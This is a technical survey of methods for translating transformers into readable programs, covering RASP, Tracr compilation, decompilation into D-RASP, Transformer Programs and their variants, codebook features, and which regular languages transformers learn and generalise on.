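RASP stands for Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, proposed it to do for transformers what finite automata do for recurrent networks. Every variable in a RASP program is a sequence with one value per position, and the language has three main operations:

- A select compares positions in pairs and marks which ones each position will draw on.
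- An aggregate averages a variable over the marked positions.
- A per-position operation computes a new value at each position from the values already there.

A select followed by an aggregate corresponds to an attention head, and a per-position operation corresponds to a feedforward network. RASP has no loops that run longer on longer inputs, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

For example, this program computes the share of a's in the prefix read so far:

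```
so_far = select(indices, indices, <=)
share  = aggregate(so_far, 1 if tokens == "a" else 0)
```

On the string aab, the per-position operation in the second line gives 1, 1, 0. For each position, the select marks that position and all earlier ones. Averaging the values at the marked positions gives 1, 1 and 2/3.

A RASP program also shows how many layers and heads are enough for a task. Weiss and colleagues' program for reversing a string needs two layers with one head each. Transformers of that size learned the task with an average accuracy of 99.9%, but one-layer transformers reached only 23.1%. Their sorting program also needs two layers, yet one-layer transformers sorted with 99.0% accuracy. Those transformers spread their attention fairly evenly, so they had apparently learned to count each symbol and read the sorted order from the counts. A transformer therefore doesn't necessarily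 learn the program a person would write for the same task.

### From programs to weights, and back again

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. It converts each per-position operation into a feedforward block and each select–aggregate pair into an attention head, then assigns both to layers. Each variable gets its own directions in the residual stream. When compiled, a program much like the one above has a residual stream 14 numbers wide. Twelve hold the input, one records whether the current symbol is the one to count, and one holds the running share.

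Researchers can test interpretability methods on a compiled transformer because they know its mechanism. Several groups also tried to recover the program from the weights. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, generated about 533,000 random programs of 5 to 12 lines, compiled them with Tracr, and trained another transformer to translate the weights back into code. On 1,000 new programs, the trained model reproduced 26% exactly, and 73% of its outputs computed the same function as the original.

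This does not carry over to ordinary transformers. Thurnherr and Riesen point out that compiled weights are mostly zeros, whereas gradient descent produces dense weights with little visible structure. Their decompiler also had about a thousand times as many parameters as the networks it decompiled. Unlike ordinary transformers, Tracr's compiled models have no layer normalisation, and *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that they often have more layers than they need.

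Even a little training can make a compiled network compute differently from its program. Lindner and colleagues used gradient descent to compress a compiled sorting network into a narrower residual stream, while penalising changes in what each layer computed. The compressed network still sorted almost perfectly, but the average cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the original's was only about 0.8. It seemed to store each symbol's target position as a single number instead of in a separate dimension for each position.

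### Rewriting the weights exactly

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) translate the weights of normally trained transformers into D-RASP, a dialect of RASP, and then simplify the resulting program. The method applies to networks like GPT-2, which add a learned position vector to each symbol's embedding.

A D-RASP program starts with two variables. At position i, token(i) is a vector with a 1 in the entry for the symbol there and 0 elsewhere, and pos(i) does the same for the position. If the columns of E and P are the network's vectors for symbols and positions, the input to the first layer is

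x_i = E token(i) + P pos(i)

An attention head with query matrix Q and key matrix K scores position s, as seen from position i, by x_iᵀ QᵀK x_s (leaving out the scaling). Substituting the sum for x_i and x_s and multiplying out gives four terms, one for each pairing of token and pos. The first is

token(i)ᵀ (EᵀQᵀKE) token(s)

The matrix in brackets has one row and one column per symbol, so its size no longer depends on the width of the residual stream. Each entry is the score from one symbol to another, so a person can read the matrix as a table. In D-RASP, each of the four terms becomes a select, and an aggregate applies the softmax to their sum. These selects give graded scores instead of the yes-or-no marks used in the original RASP.

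The head's output splits in the same way. A weighted average of the vectors x_s is E times the average of the token vectors plus P times the average of the pos vectors. These two averages become new variables, one indexed by symbols and one by positions. The feedforward network becomes a per-position operation, and project operations turn every variable into scores for the output labels. A transformer with one layer and one head becomes a 13-line program.

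In deeper networks, every variable can pass through every head of the next layer, so the program needs one variable for each path through the network. With four heads per layer and a separate feedforward operation for each variable, the number of variables grows from 2 to 20, 200, 2,000 and 20,000 over four layers. Each head also needs a select for every pair of variables it can read, so each head in the last layer needs four million selects. The program has 16,201,616 lines, compared with 56 for one layer with four heads.

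Multiplying out works only if everything between two attention layers is linear or has its own line in the program. Layer normalisation has no line of its own, and it isn't linear because it divides by the standard deviation of a vector's entries, which changes from input to input. Huang and colleagues therefore assume that a constant can replace the division with hardly any effect on the outputs. They prove that if the replacement changes nothing, the program computes exactly the same outputs as the transformer, and the residual stream at every layer is a linear function of the program's variables. The translation then describes the network's internal computation as well as its behaviour.

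### Cutting the program down

A program of sixteen million lines is too long to understand, so the second step is to find a small part of it that still gives the transformer's answers. Huang and colleagues attach an adjustable gate to each connection. A closed gate replaces the information passing through it with a learned constant. Training closes as many gates as possible while keeping the outputs close to the original ones. It also fits the constants that replace the division in layer normalisation. The method prunes connections between whole heads and layers first, then individual paths, and finally individual selects, so that the full program never has to be written out.

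Next, the method tries to replace what remains with simple primitives from a library. The primitives for select include "attend to the same symbol", "attend to the previous position" and "attend equally to everything". One primitive for feedforward networks keeps only the largest entry of a vector. In the published programs, the library covers 34% of the selects, 30% of the projections and 19% of the feedforward operations. For the others, a person has to interpret a matrix or look at how the operation responds to sample inputs.

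Huang and colleagues measure success by match accuracy, the share of inputs on which the program and the transformer give the same answer at every position used in training. Decompilation succeeds if a pruned program matches the transformer on at least 90% of random inputs with up to 150 symbols, and the result is the shortest such program.

How strict the 90% threshold is depends on the task. Finding the most frequent symbol requires one answer per string, so the program may be wrong on one string in ten. For a formal language, a string counts as agreement only if every label at every position matches. If errors were independent, 90% agreement on strings of 75 symbols would require the right labels at about 99.9% of positions. The threshold also applies before the primitives are inserted. Two of the published programs fall below it afterwards, to 80% and 86%, though final agreement averages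 95%.

### Which transformers could be decompiled

The experiments covered 11 algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and copying, and 17 regular languages. Huang and colleagues trained transformers with one, two or four layers on strings of up to 50 symbols, tested them on longer ones, and kept at least the model that generalised best for each task. For the regular languages, they trained the transformers to predict the next symbol, using only valid strings.

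All eight algorithmic tasks with good length generalisation gave a program. The three without it (copying strings with repeated symbols, Parity and binary addition) did not. The results for regular languages were more mixed:

| Languages | Strings of 101–150 symbols labelled correctly | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tomita 1, 2 and 7 | 100% | decompiled |
| D_2, D_4, D_12 | 100%, 98.3%, 97.4% | decompiled |
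| Length modulo 2 | 100% | decompiled |
| `a+b+c+d+e+` and `{a,b}*d{b,c}*` | 100% | decompiled |
| Tomita 4, D_3, Length modulo 4, `(abab)*`, `{0,1,2}*02*` | 100% | failed |
| Tomita 3, 5 and 6 | 88.3%, 21.6%, 2.3% | failed |

The method produced a program for 9 of the 14 languages with good length generalisation and for none of the other three. All eight failures happened because no version with linear layer normalisation matched the transformer on 90% of inputs.

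The language itself probably didn't cause the failure on D_3, since the method worked for D_2, D_4 and D_12. The D_2 and D_3 models were also the same size. There was only one model per language, so another training run on D_3 might well have produced a program.

The result for `{0,1,2}*02*`, the language of strings whose last symbol other than 2 is a 0, has a better explanation. Huang and colleagues prove that a restricted form of D-RASP that does not use positions is equivalent to C-RASP, a dialect based on counting. Earlier theory shows that C-RASP cannot express this language, because counts do not determine which symbol came last. The transformer's perfect score may be partly due to easy test strings, since the researchers did not design any to be especially hard for this language.

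Where simplification worked, it made programs much shorter. On the task of finding the most frequent symbol, the 56-line program and the 16,201,616-line program both shrank to the same three lines. The first line averages the token vectors over the whole string, which gives each symbol's share of the string. The second uses these shares as scores, and the third predicts the symbol with the highest score.

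The program for copying a string without repeated symbols uses two attention steps. The first stores the preceding symbol at each position. The second finds the position whose stored symbol matches the current one and outputs the symbol there. If the string is 14, 23, 6, 9 and the program has just written 23, the second step finds the 6, because 23 is stored at that position. Interpretability researchers had already found this mechanism, called an induction head, in language models.

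Successful decompilation and length generalisation do not always coincide. Huang and colleagues also trained ten models with different random seeds for each of the eight algorithmic tasks. Of these 80 models, 56 generalised and 56 were decompiled into a program, but each group included at least three models that were not in the other. Decompiling the ten models for the most-frequent-symbol task gave the same program each time, whereas decompiling seven models for another copying task gave four different programs.

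### The D_4 program

Huang and colleagues write a for an opening bracket and b for a closing one. Their transformer for D_4, balanced brackets nested at most four deep, has one layer with two heads and a residual stream 256 numbers wide. In simplified notation, it reduces to this program, which uses only one of the heads:

```
1. shares = aggregate(token)
2. scores = feedforward(shares)
3. logits = project(scores, identity)
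4. labels = sigmoid(logits)
```

Line 1 has no select, so it averages over all positions equally, giving the shares of the prefix taken up by the start marker, a and b. Line 2 is the feedforward network, which turns these shares into one score per possible next symbol. Line 3 passes the scores on unchanged, and line 4 turns each positive score into a "yes" and each negative one into a "no".

Line 2 does not match any primitive in the library. By looking at sample inputs, the researchers found that it follows these rules:

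- An a may come next if the share of a minus the share of b is less than four times the share of the start marker.
- A b may come next if the share of a is larger than the share of b.
- The string may end if the two shares are equal.

As in the idealised Parity transformer, the start marker's share is the unit that turns shares into counts. The marker followed by aab takes up four positions, so the marker has a share of 1/4, a has 1/2 and b has 1/4. a's share exceeds b's by 1/4, which is one unit, so the nesting depth is one.

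| Prefix | Marker | a | b | Difference in units | What may come next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | a or the end |
| aab | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1 | a or b |
| aabb | 1/5 | 2/5 | 2/5 | 0 | a or the end |
| aaaa | 1/5 | 4/5 | 0 | 4 | b |

The program recomputes the depth, which is the state of the DFA, instead of storing it. When another b follows aab, the network averages over all five positions and obtains a depth of zero from the new shares, rather than subtracting one from the previous depth. As the string grows, one level of nesting corresponds to a smaller difference. After 150 symbols the difference is only 1/151, which probably makes long strings harder to label correctly.

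The rules fail on invalid prefixes. Line 1 ignores the order of the symbols, so the program gives the same output for ba as for ab and allows ba to end, although its first bracket closes before any has opened. It also treats aaaaab, which was briefly five levels deep, the same as aaaa. Like the machines that Adriaensen and Maene extracted from transformers trained on valid strings, the program has no garbage state. It still rejects ba if every symbol is checked, because it does not allow a b at the start.

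The original transformer may not make the same mistakes. The agreement figures come from valid strings, and pruning may have removed connections that matter only on invalid ones. Running the transformer on ba would show whether it makes the same mistake on that string.

A RASP program can handle invalid prefixes with one more attention step. Weiss and colleagues' bracket program computes the balance at every position, then uses a second aggregate to check whether the balance was ever negative. This step reads values computed at earlier positions, so the program needs two layers, one more than the D_4 transformer has.

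### What the other programs use in place of a state

Some languages don't require looking back at all. In `a+b+c+d+e+`, a run of a's comes first, then a run of b's and so on up to e, so the current symbol alone determines what may follow. The program has two lines and no aggregate:

```
1. logits = project(token, matrix)
2. labels = sigmoid(logits)
```

The matrix in line 1 allows a or b after an a, b or c after a b, and e or the end after an e. Here the input symbol identifies the state, so the matrix rows give the state diagram without its garbage state. In the D_4 program, no single symbol of the prefix identifies the state.

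The programs for the nine decompiled languages replace the state in several ways:

| Language | What the program uses |
|---|---|
| Tomita 1 | nothing, because it gives the same answer everywhere |
| Tomita 2 and `a+b+c+d+e+` | the current symbol |
| `{a,b}*d{b,c}*` | whether the prefix contains a d |
| Length modulo 2 | the current position and the position of the start marker |
| D_2, D_4, D_12 | the shares of opening and closing brackets |
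| Tomita 7 | two attention steps that detect which symbols came before which |

The program for Tomita 1 always allows a 1 or the end of the string. L* extracted a single-state machine with the same behaviour from Adriaensen and Maene's transformers.

Of the three bracket programs, those for D_2 and D_12 give opening and closing brackets unequal weights in the average and need extra lines to correct for this. The D_12 program has 14 lines, and one of its feedforward operations partly cancels the errors of another.

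### Programs and automata as explanations

A DFA shows which prefixes are equivalent, but its transitions need not match any step inside the transformer. Each regular language has only one smallest DFA, apart from the names of the states, so it is easy to check whether two DFAs accept the same language.

A program shows which information the network uses and how the network combines it. Line 1 of the D_4 program shows that order is irrelevant, so a reader can predict the mistake on ba. A program can also stay small when the equivalent DFA grows. For example, raising the depth limit from 4 to 100 would change one number in the D_4 rules but increase the smallest DFA from 6 states to 102.

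Comparing two programs can also reveal a difference in method that a description of behaviour would miss. Huang and colleagues decompiled a transformer at two points while it was being trained to copy strings in which no pair of neighbouring symbols occurs twice. At both points, it copied more than 99% of strings with 101 to 150 symbols correctly, but its method had changed. The earlier program matches the current symbol and the one before it in separate selects, then adds the scores. In the later program, a feedforward layer first combines three neighbouring symbols into one variable.

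The drawback of a program is that its states are implicit. Huang and colleagues do not convert their programs into automata, but for D_4 one can do this by hand. The rules depend only on d, the number of a's minus the number of b's. An a raises d by one and a b lowers it by one, so d and the next symbol determine the new d, which gives the transitions of a state machine.

Taken literally, this machine has infinitely many states, because d can rise to 5, 6 and beyond on invalid strings. The program does not treat the prefixes aaaaa and aaaaaa as equivalent, because after five more b's only the first can end. If we restore the garbage state, as with Adriaensen and Maene's machines, that state and the values 0 to 4 are the six states of the smallest DFA for D_4.

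For programs whose rules are harder to read, L* could use the program as its teacher. However, the resulting DFA would describe the program, which may disagree with the transformer on a tenth of inputs or more. Querying the transformer itself is a better way to find the transformer's errors.

### Transformers without a short program

One objection to decompiling is that it works mainly on models that generalise well, while an explanation would be most useful for models that fail. L* does not have this restriction. Bhattamishra and colleagues used their version of it to find the errors of an imperfect Parity model, whereas decompiling the Parity model here produced no program.

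Huang and colleagues reply that one should not expect to extract a program from models that fail to generalise to longer strings. Earlier work conjectured that transformers generalise in this way when a short RASP program exists for the task. A model that does not generalise probably relies on a complicated mix of heuristics, so there is no short program to extract. On this view, extraction fails because of how these transformers work, not because the method is defective.

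One of their experiments supports this only in part. They took six models that were almost perfect up to length 50 but did badly beyond length 100, and tried to simplify them, matching their behaviour only on strings of up to 50 symbols. Three still could not be simplified with linear layer normalisation, so their computations seem complicated even where their answers are right. The other three could be, which suggests they contain a fairly simple procedure for familiar lengths. That procedure does not match what they do on longer strings, so it cannot explain why they fail there.

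The reply also doesn't cover the five languages on which the transformers generalised perfectly but could not be decompiled into a program. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the method can miss a short program if layer normalisation is essential or if a feedforward network does not split into separate parts. They describe this as uncommon, which is true of the algorithmic tasks, but it affected more than a third of the regular languages with good generalisation. Failing to decompile a transformer is therefore weak evidence that it contains no short program.

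It would be useful to test the method on networks with known programs. One could compile programs into weights, train the networks further with layer normalisation added, and measure how often the method recovers a short program while the original mechanism is still in place. This would estimate how often the method misses a program that exists.

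## Can a transformer be trained so that a program can be read directly from it?

Decompiling an ordinary transformer can fail even when the transformer has learned the language well, as happened with five of the regular languages in Huang and colleagues' experiments. Researchers can instead restrict the network before training so that it can only learn computations that translate directly into code. Attention then picks single positions rather than averaging over many, and the residual stream holds separate variables instead of one dense vector. The translation loses little or nothing, but training is hard because gradient descent has to find a good solution within these limits.

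### Transformer Programs

Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, restrict a transformer in four ways:

- Each layer writes its output into new coordinates of the residual stream instead of adding it to the old ones. The residual stream is then a list of named variables, such as the symbol, the position and the output of each head.
- A copying head compares one variable at the current position with one variable at the others. A table assigns exactly one matching value to each value of the first variable. The head copies a third variable from the nearest match, or from the start marker if there is no match.
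- A counting head adds up numbers from all the matching positions. In the simplest case, it counts the matches.
- A feedforward layer reads two variables and outputs one, so a lookup table describes it completely.

A linear classifier, whose weights are ordinary real numbers, turns the variables into scores for the possible labels.

Gradient descent works by small adjustments, but a choice such as which variable to read is all or nothing. During training, each choice is therefore a weighted mixture of the options. If option i has the learned score z_i, its weight is

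p_i = exp((z_i + g_i) / τ) / Σ_j exp((z_j + g_j) / τ)

Here g_i is random noise, which makes the network try different options, and τ is a temperature that falls from 3 to 0.01 during training. This is called Gumbel-softmax sampling. Without the noise, two options with scores of 2 and 1 have weights of 0.58 and 0.42 at the initial temperature. At the final temperature, the first option has practically all the weight. After training, the software keeps only the highest-scoring option for each choice and writes the result as Python code, which gives exactly the same outputs as the network with those choices fixed.

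Friedman and colleagues tested the method on seven algorithmic tasks and some others. Two of the algorithmic tasks, Dyck-1 and Dyck-2, involve balanced brackets. The digit in these names is the number of bracket types, whereas in D_1 and D_2 it is the maximum depth. After every symbol, the network has to label the prefix as balanced (T), incomplete but still valid (P) or invalid (F). The garbage state therefore has its own label, while all depths above zero share the label P. The best programs labelled 99.30% of positions correctly on Dyck-1 and 99.09% on Dyck-2.

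The strings had only 15 brackets. With one type of bracket, there are 32,768 possible strings, and the 16,000 training strings cover almost half of them. The programs do not work on longer strings, because the position is a variable with 16 possible values and the code has no rule for a 17th. On other tasks, the researchers trained new models with the maximum length and the alphabet size raised from 8 to 16, and accuracy fell. In the hardest setting, it was more than 50 points below that of ordinary transformers.

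The closest thing to a state in a Transformer Program is the set of values its variables take at the last position. Prefixes can be grouped by whether they agree on all these values, without clustering. But the heads attend to the whole prefix again at the next position, so, as in an ordinary transformer, prefixes that agree now may differ after the same symbol. One therefore can't read a transition table from the code, and has to run the program on many prefixes or use it as the teacher for L*.

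The programs are also much larger than the machine they imitate. With one type of bracket, ten states are enough to label every string of 15 brackets correctly: one for each depth from 0 to 7, one for any greater depth, and the garbage state. A string that reaches depth 8 has at most seven symbols left, too few to close all its brackets. The best learned program has 9,975 lines before automatic pruning and 892 after.

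### A circuit for mismatched brackets

Friedman and colleagues show one part of a program for two types of bracket, and { }. It detects an opening bracket directly followed by a closing bracket of the wrong type:

1. A head in the first layer copies the previous symbol to each position.
2. A feedforward layer looks up the pair of symbols. For `(}` and `{)` it outputs 13, an arbitrary value that marks a mismatch.
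3. A head in the second layer searches the prefix for a 13, which makes the mark available at later positions.

On the string `(}()`, the circuit works as follows.

| Position | Symbol | Mismatch here? | Earlier mark found? | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ( | no | no | P |
| 2 | } | yes | no | F |
| 3 | ( | no | no | F |
| 4 | ) | no | yes | F |

A DFA would enter the garbage state at position 2 and stay there, but this circuit has to find the mark again at every later position. It doesn't find it at position 3, because there the head searches for the value 4 instead of 13. Other parts of the program may make up for this. They also have to catch mismatches between brackets that are not neighbours, as in `(()}`.

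### How often the bracket programs are wrong

In *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) found a complete program that leaves the garbage state. It labels a mismatched closing bracket as invalid, then labels the next prefix as incomplete but valid.

They trained 240 models for each of nine tasks and counted how many strings had every label correct. The table shows the model they selected as best for each bracket task.

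| Bracket types | Labels correct | Strings with every label correct |
|---|---|---|
| One | 99.89% | 98.60% |
| Two | 99.35% | 95.75% |

Both programs failed on some strings of the length used in training. For example, the program for one type of bracket labelled a string as valid although it had more closing brackets than opening ones.

The architecture can represent a correct program for both tasks, at least up to a chosen length, but training did not find one. Lee and colleagues wrote such programs by hand, using six layers. They then trained five six-layer models per task, and the best of these labelled 97.55% of strings correctly with one type of bracket and 96.50% with two.

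Having the code makes errors easier to explain. In another task, the network had to output how often each symbol occurs in the input. One program made no errors on its test set but answered "six" for seven copies of the same symbol. The code showed that it had counted to seven correctly. No training example required the answer "seven", so the classifier had no such label. After the researchers added examples with larger counts, five retrained networks gave the right answer on all 335,922 possible inputs. This proves that they are correct, but only for inputs up to the length tested.

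### Adaptive Transformer Programs

Lai-Dang, Kang and Son (2025), in *Adaptive Transformer Programs*, tried to make these networks more flexible and easier to train. They made three changes:

- As the temperature falls, training shifts from softmax to sparsemax, a similar function that can give an option a weight of exactly zero.
- Copying heads combine the one-to-one matching table with graded scores, and a learned gate sets the balance between them.
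- Counting heads also receive information about position.

The table compares their results with their own runs of the original method. The "double histogram" task is to count, for each symbol, how many different symbols occur equally often.

| Task | Original: labels correct, lines | Adaptive: labels correct, lines |
|---|---|---|
| Brackets, one type | 99.69%, 1,297 | 99.93%, 1,086 |
| Brackets, two types | 97.98%, 1,316 | 98.14%, 1,065 |
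| Double histogram | 66.78%, 586 | 91.81%, 513 |
| Ranking symbols by frequency | 76.44%, 1,334 | 80.80%, 894 |

The programs became shorter on all eight algorithmic tasks, but the gains in accuracy are less certain. Friedman and colleagues had already reported 98.40% on the double histogram and 99.09% on two types of bracket with the original method, both higher than the adaptive results. The large improvement on the double histogram therefore seems to come mainly from a weak baseline. Lee and colleagues also tried the changes in their own implementation, where average accuracy on ranking by frequency fell from 81.78% to 64.98%.

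The state is no easier to find in the adaptive version, because its heads still search the whole prefix at every position. Graded scores may even make a head harder to read, because they rank all the possible values, while a matching table gives only one to look for. Friedman and colleagues had considered such scores and expected them to make programs longer and more complex.

### The Discrete Transformer

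The Discrete Transformer in *Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) uses plain numbers as variables and separates moving information from arithmetic. An attention head can only copy a number from one position to another. A small feedforward network then computes a new number from two numbers at the same position. Training gradually narrows each choice of position or input to a single option, using the mixture of softmax and sparsemax that Lai-Dang and colleagues introduced.

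To extract a program, the software tests whether each head copies from a fixed distance, or copies the largest or smallest number in a recent window. It describes each feedforward network by symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the recorded inputs and outputs. Finally, it works backwards from the output and joins the pieces that contribute to it. The feedforward networks remain continuous, so the formulas are approximations, unlike the lookup tables of Transformer Programs.

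Zhang and colleagues tested 29 tasks, 24 of which have whole-number answers. The extracted programs reached an accuracy of 1.00 on 20 of those 24, including Parity and the running sum modulo 3, which both have small DFAs. The published programs have about 30 lines or fewer.

### A learned program for counting modulo 3

One program computes the running sum modulo 3. After the digits 2, 2 and 1, the running totals are 2, 1 and 2. The DFA has three states, one for each possible total (0, 1 and 2).

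The program has two attention heads, which both copy the number from nine positions back. This distance fits a sequence of ten digits followed by their ten running totals. From the position of one total, nine places back is the next digit to add. Let q be the previous total, x the next digit and s = q + x. With the coefficients rounded to two decimal places, the program computes

u = 1.25 / (s + 0.59) + 1.05 / (s − 2.53) − 1.69

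output = 0.16q + 0.15x − 0.53u

and rounds the output to the nearest whole number.

| s | u | Output | Rounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1.59 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 2 | −3.19 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.0 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.70 | 1.0 | 1 |

The second fraction changes sign between s = 2 and s = 3, which brings the output back to 0. The formula is a fit to these five sums, not a general rule for remainders. For a total of 2 and a digit of 3, it gives about 1.3 instead of 2. For the digits 0, 1 and 2, however, it gives the complete transition table:

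| Previous total | Digit 0 | Digit 1 | Digit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

This is the DFA's one-step function δ, and the program applies it at each step. It can do this because the previous total is part of the input, as in the chain-of-thought models of Zhang, Du and colleagues. The published code processes all the totals at once, so it appears to receive correct previous totals. If it used its own outputs instead, one mistake would carry over to every later total.

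Most of the failures fit the same explanation, which is that the previous output doesn't directly state the information needed for the next step. When a program divides a binary number by three, each output is a digit of the quotient, which doesn't reveal the remainder. The extracted program's accuracy on this task was only 0.67. Checking brackets requires the nesting depth and adding binary numbers requires the carry, and accuracy on these tasks was 0.98 and 0.99. The figure for brackets may be less impressive than it looks, because always answering "not balanced" is right for about 95% of prefixes of random ten-bracket strings.

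Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that passing a state along a sequence may require more layers as the sequence grows. The program above also works only for strings of ten digits, because the distance of nine is fixed. The transition table doesn't have this limit, so a reader could use it to build a machine for strings of any length.

### Codebook features

In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) make a trained transformer's activations discrete. They insert a codebook, a list of thousands of learned vectors called codes, after each attention head, feedforward layer or both. The network replaces each output with the code that has the highest cosine similarity to it, or with the sum of the k most similar codes. They then train the whole network further so that it adapts to the codes. This lets them check whether the codes match the states of a known machine, but it doesn't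 produce a program, because the layers between the codebooks are still ordinary neural layers.

The test machine had 100 states, each with ten randomly chosen, equally likely successors. A four-layer transformer read the states as two-digit numbers, one digit at a time, so the sequence 18, 00, 39 became 1, 8, 0, 0, 3, 9. The table shows how often the transformer generated valid transitions. Choosing the next state at random would give a valid transition 10% of the time.

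| Codebooks | Codes used at a time | Valid transitions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 96.77% |
| Attention heads only | 1 | 96.39% |
| Attention heads and feedforward layers | 1 | 63.65% |
| Attention heads and feedforward layers | 16 | 91.53% |
| Attention heads and feedforward layers | 128 | 95.82% |

In the model with 63.65% valid transitions, Tamkin and colleagues found codes in the last three feedforward layers that were active on the second digit of a particular state. When such a code was active, the input was in the corresponding state 97.1% of the time on average, compared with 70.5% for the best single neurons. Replacing the feedforward codes with those of another state moved the next-digit predictions most of the way to that state's.

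Several states sometimes shared a code. This happened more often in the later layers, and the states that shared a code tended to have similar predictions for the next digit.

The experiment is a weak test of state tracking because the last two digits name the state, so the network only has to recognise it, not work it out from earlier symbols. One could build an approximate transition table by listing the likely successors for each state's codes, but it would contain many errors because more than a third of the transitions this model generated were invalid. Using codebooks on a transformer trained on Parity, where the input doesn't contain the state, would be a more informative test.

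### What the constraints cost

Making the choices discrete can break a working solution. Lee and colleagues trained a network for addition that solved 90.50% of problems partway through training, while its choices were still mixtures, but the program extracted from it at that point solved only 14.16%. On the double histogram, all five of their networks were almost perfect at some stage, but only one was still almost perfect once its choices had become discrete.

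Friedman and colleagues studied why training has difficulty with reversing a string, a task that a two-layer program can solve. With random initial weights, accuracy was about 24%. When they set the attention heads and the feedforward layer's inputs to the correct solution and trained the rest, accuracy rose to 99.9% in two of three runs and 80.8% in the third. When they left only the choice of variables for the second attention head to training, accuracy fell to 20% or less. When they left the choice of feedforward inputs to training instead, it was about 95%. The attention choices therefore seem to be the main obstacle.

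A long program may also explain very little. Two of Lee and colleagues' programs for ranking symbols by frequency each have more than 2,000 lines and 96 learned components. The researchers could trace individual wrong answers through the code but did not recover the overall method.

The program describes the constrained network, and the constraints help determine what that network learns. This is the most important limitation for understanding transformers in general. For example, the Discrete Transformer usually finds the larger of two neighbouring numbers by arithmetic, but when Zhang and colleagues removed the feedforward networks, an attention head selected the larger number directly. Friedman and colleagues trained versions of their bracket programs without counting heads, and these were about as accurate as those with them, at 99.43% and 99.17%. The ordinary transformer that Huang and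 colleagues decompiled for D_4 instead compares the shares of opening and closing brackets. A learned bracket program may therefore solve the task differently from an ordinary transformer.

Codebooks stay closer to an ordinary transformer because they start from one, but they still change it. When Tamkin and colleagues froze the original weights and trained only the codes for the attention heads, 58.48% of transitions were valid, compared with 96.39% when they trained the whole network.

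## Which regular languages do transformers learn well enough for the right machine to come out?

The number of symbols that matter is a better guide to how hard a language is for a transformer to learn than the number of states in its machine. Parity has two states and the grid language G_3 has three, yet one-layer transformers trained on strings of 32 symbols handle G_3 almost perfectly at length 100 and fail on Parity.

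### When a few symbols determine the state

In the 2024 version of their paper, Adriaensen and Maene propose that one-layer transformers generalise to longer strings when a fixed number of symbols determines the state. Attention can then select only those symbols. In Parity, the state depends on every symbol, so attention can't leave any out.

Their explanation relies on reset sequences. A string w is a reset sequence for the state r if it leads to r from every state:

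δ̂(q, w) = r for every state q

After a reset sequence, whatever came before it no longer matters. The languages that the transformers learned fall into three cases:

- **Recent symbols determine the state.** In G_2, each single symbol is a reset sequence, because a 0 always leads to the second square and a 1 to the first. In G_3, 00 and 11 are reset sequences, because two steps in the same direction always reach the end of the row.
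- **The occurrence of a symbol determines the state.** In Ones, a 0 is a reset sequence for the garbage state. No symbol leads out of that state, so a 0 anywhere in the prefix is enough.
- **The symbol at a fixed position determines the state.** First has no reset sequences, but its state depends only on the first symbol.

Parity, Length modulo q and Tomita 5 and 6 fit none of these cases. In their machines, every symbol permutes the states, so reading the same input from two different states always leads to two different states.

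The attention patterns fit this account. Adriaensen and Maene looked at the four heads of each model on the string 010101. In the Ones model, two heads attend strongly to zeros, and a third does so when the current symbol is a 1. In the First model, one head attends almost exclusively to the first symbol. In the G_2 model, all the heads attend to the current symbol. In the G_3 model, one head attends to the current symbol and one to each of the two symbols before it. The evidence comes from only one short string per language, and attention weights alone don't prove that the output depends on those symbols.

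Zhang, Wei and Sun found similar evidence with a different architecture. In *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, they trained BERT-style encoders to recognise binary numbers divisible by n. Divisibility by two depends only on the last digit, and divisibility by four only on the last two. The encoders were 100% accurate on both. Divisibility by three or five depends on every digit, and the encoders were 48% and 51% accurate, respectively. About half of the strings in the data belonged to the language, so this was no better than guessing.

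G_3 fits the hypothesis only loosely, because an alternating string contains neither 00 nor 11. After the string 010101, a walker that started on the first square is back there, but a walker that started on either of the other squares is on the second. The state therefore depends on the symbols before the alternation, however long the alternation lasts. On such a string, the G_3 model starts to confuse two squares before position 40.

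### How attention weakens as strings grow

Even when only one symbol matters, a transformer with soft attention finds it harder to use that symbol in a longer string. By Hahn's theorem, the effect of one symbol among n is at most proportional to 1/n. For one layer, the reason is fairly simple. Changing an earlier symbol changes one key and one value. If all attention scores lie between −B and B, the weight on that position is at most

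exp(B) / (n · exp(−B)) = exp(2B) / n

The weighted average can therefore change by at most order 1/n. Later layers have fixed weights, so they can usually enlarge this change by only a constant factor.

For example, suppose a head gives the 0 in a string like 0111 a score 3 higher than that of each 1. If we ignore the start marker, the 0 receives a share

exp(3) / (exp(3) + n − 1)

of the attention. This is 69% for 10 symbols, 39% for 32, 17% for 100 and only 2% for 1,000. A larger difference in scores delays the decline, but no finite difference prevents it.

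The bound is an especially serious problem for Parity because flipping any one symbol must flip the answer. The network therefore has to turn ever smaller differences into opposite outputs. Adriaensen and Maene also cite Hahn and Rofin (2024), who found that transformers are biased towards functions with low sensitivity, meaning the output rarely changes when one symbol does, and Parity has the highest sensitivity possible.

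The table shows how length affects state prediction in the 2024 results. For each language, it gives the average F1 score of three transformers and the score for always predicting the most common state.

| Language | Length 10 | Length 100 | Length 1,000 | Most common state, length 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| First | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.525 | 0.338 |
| G_2 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.956 | 0.334 |
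| G_3 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.503 | 0.169 |
| D_1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| D_2 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
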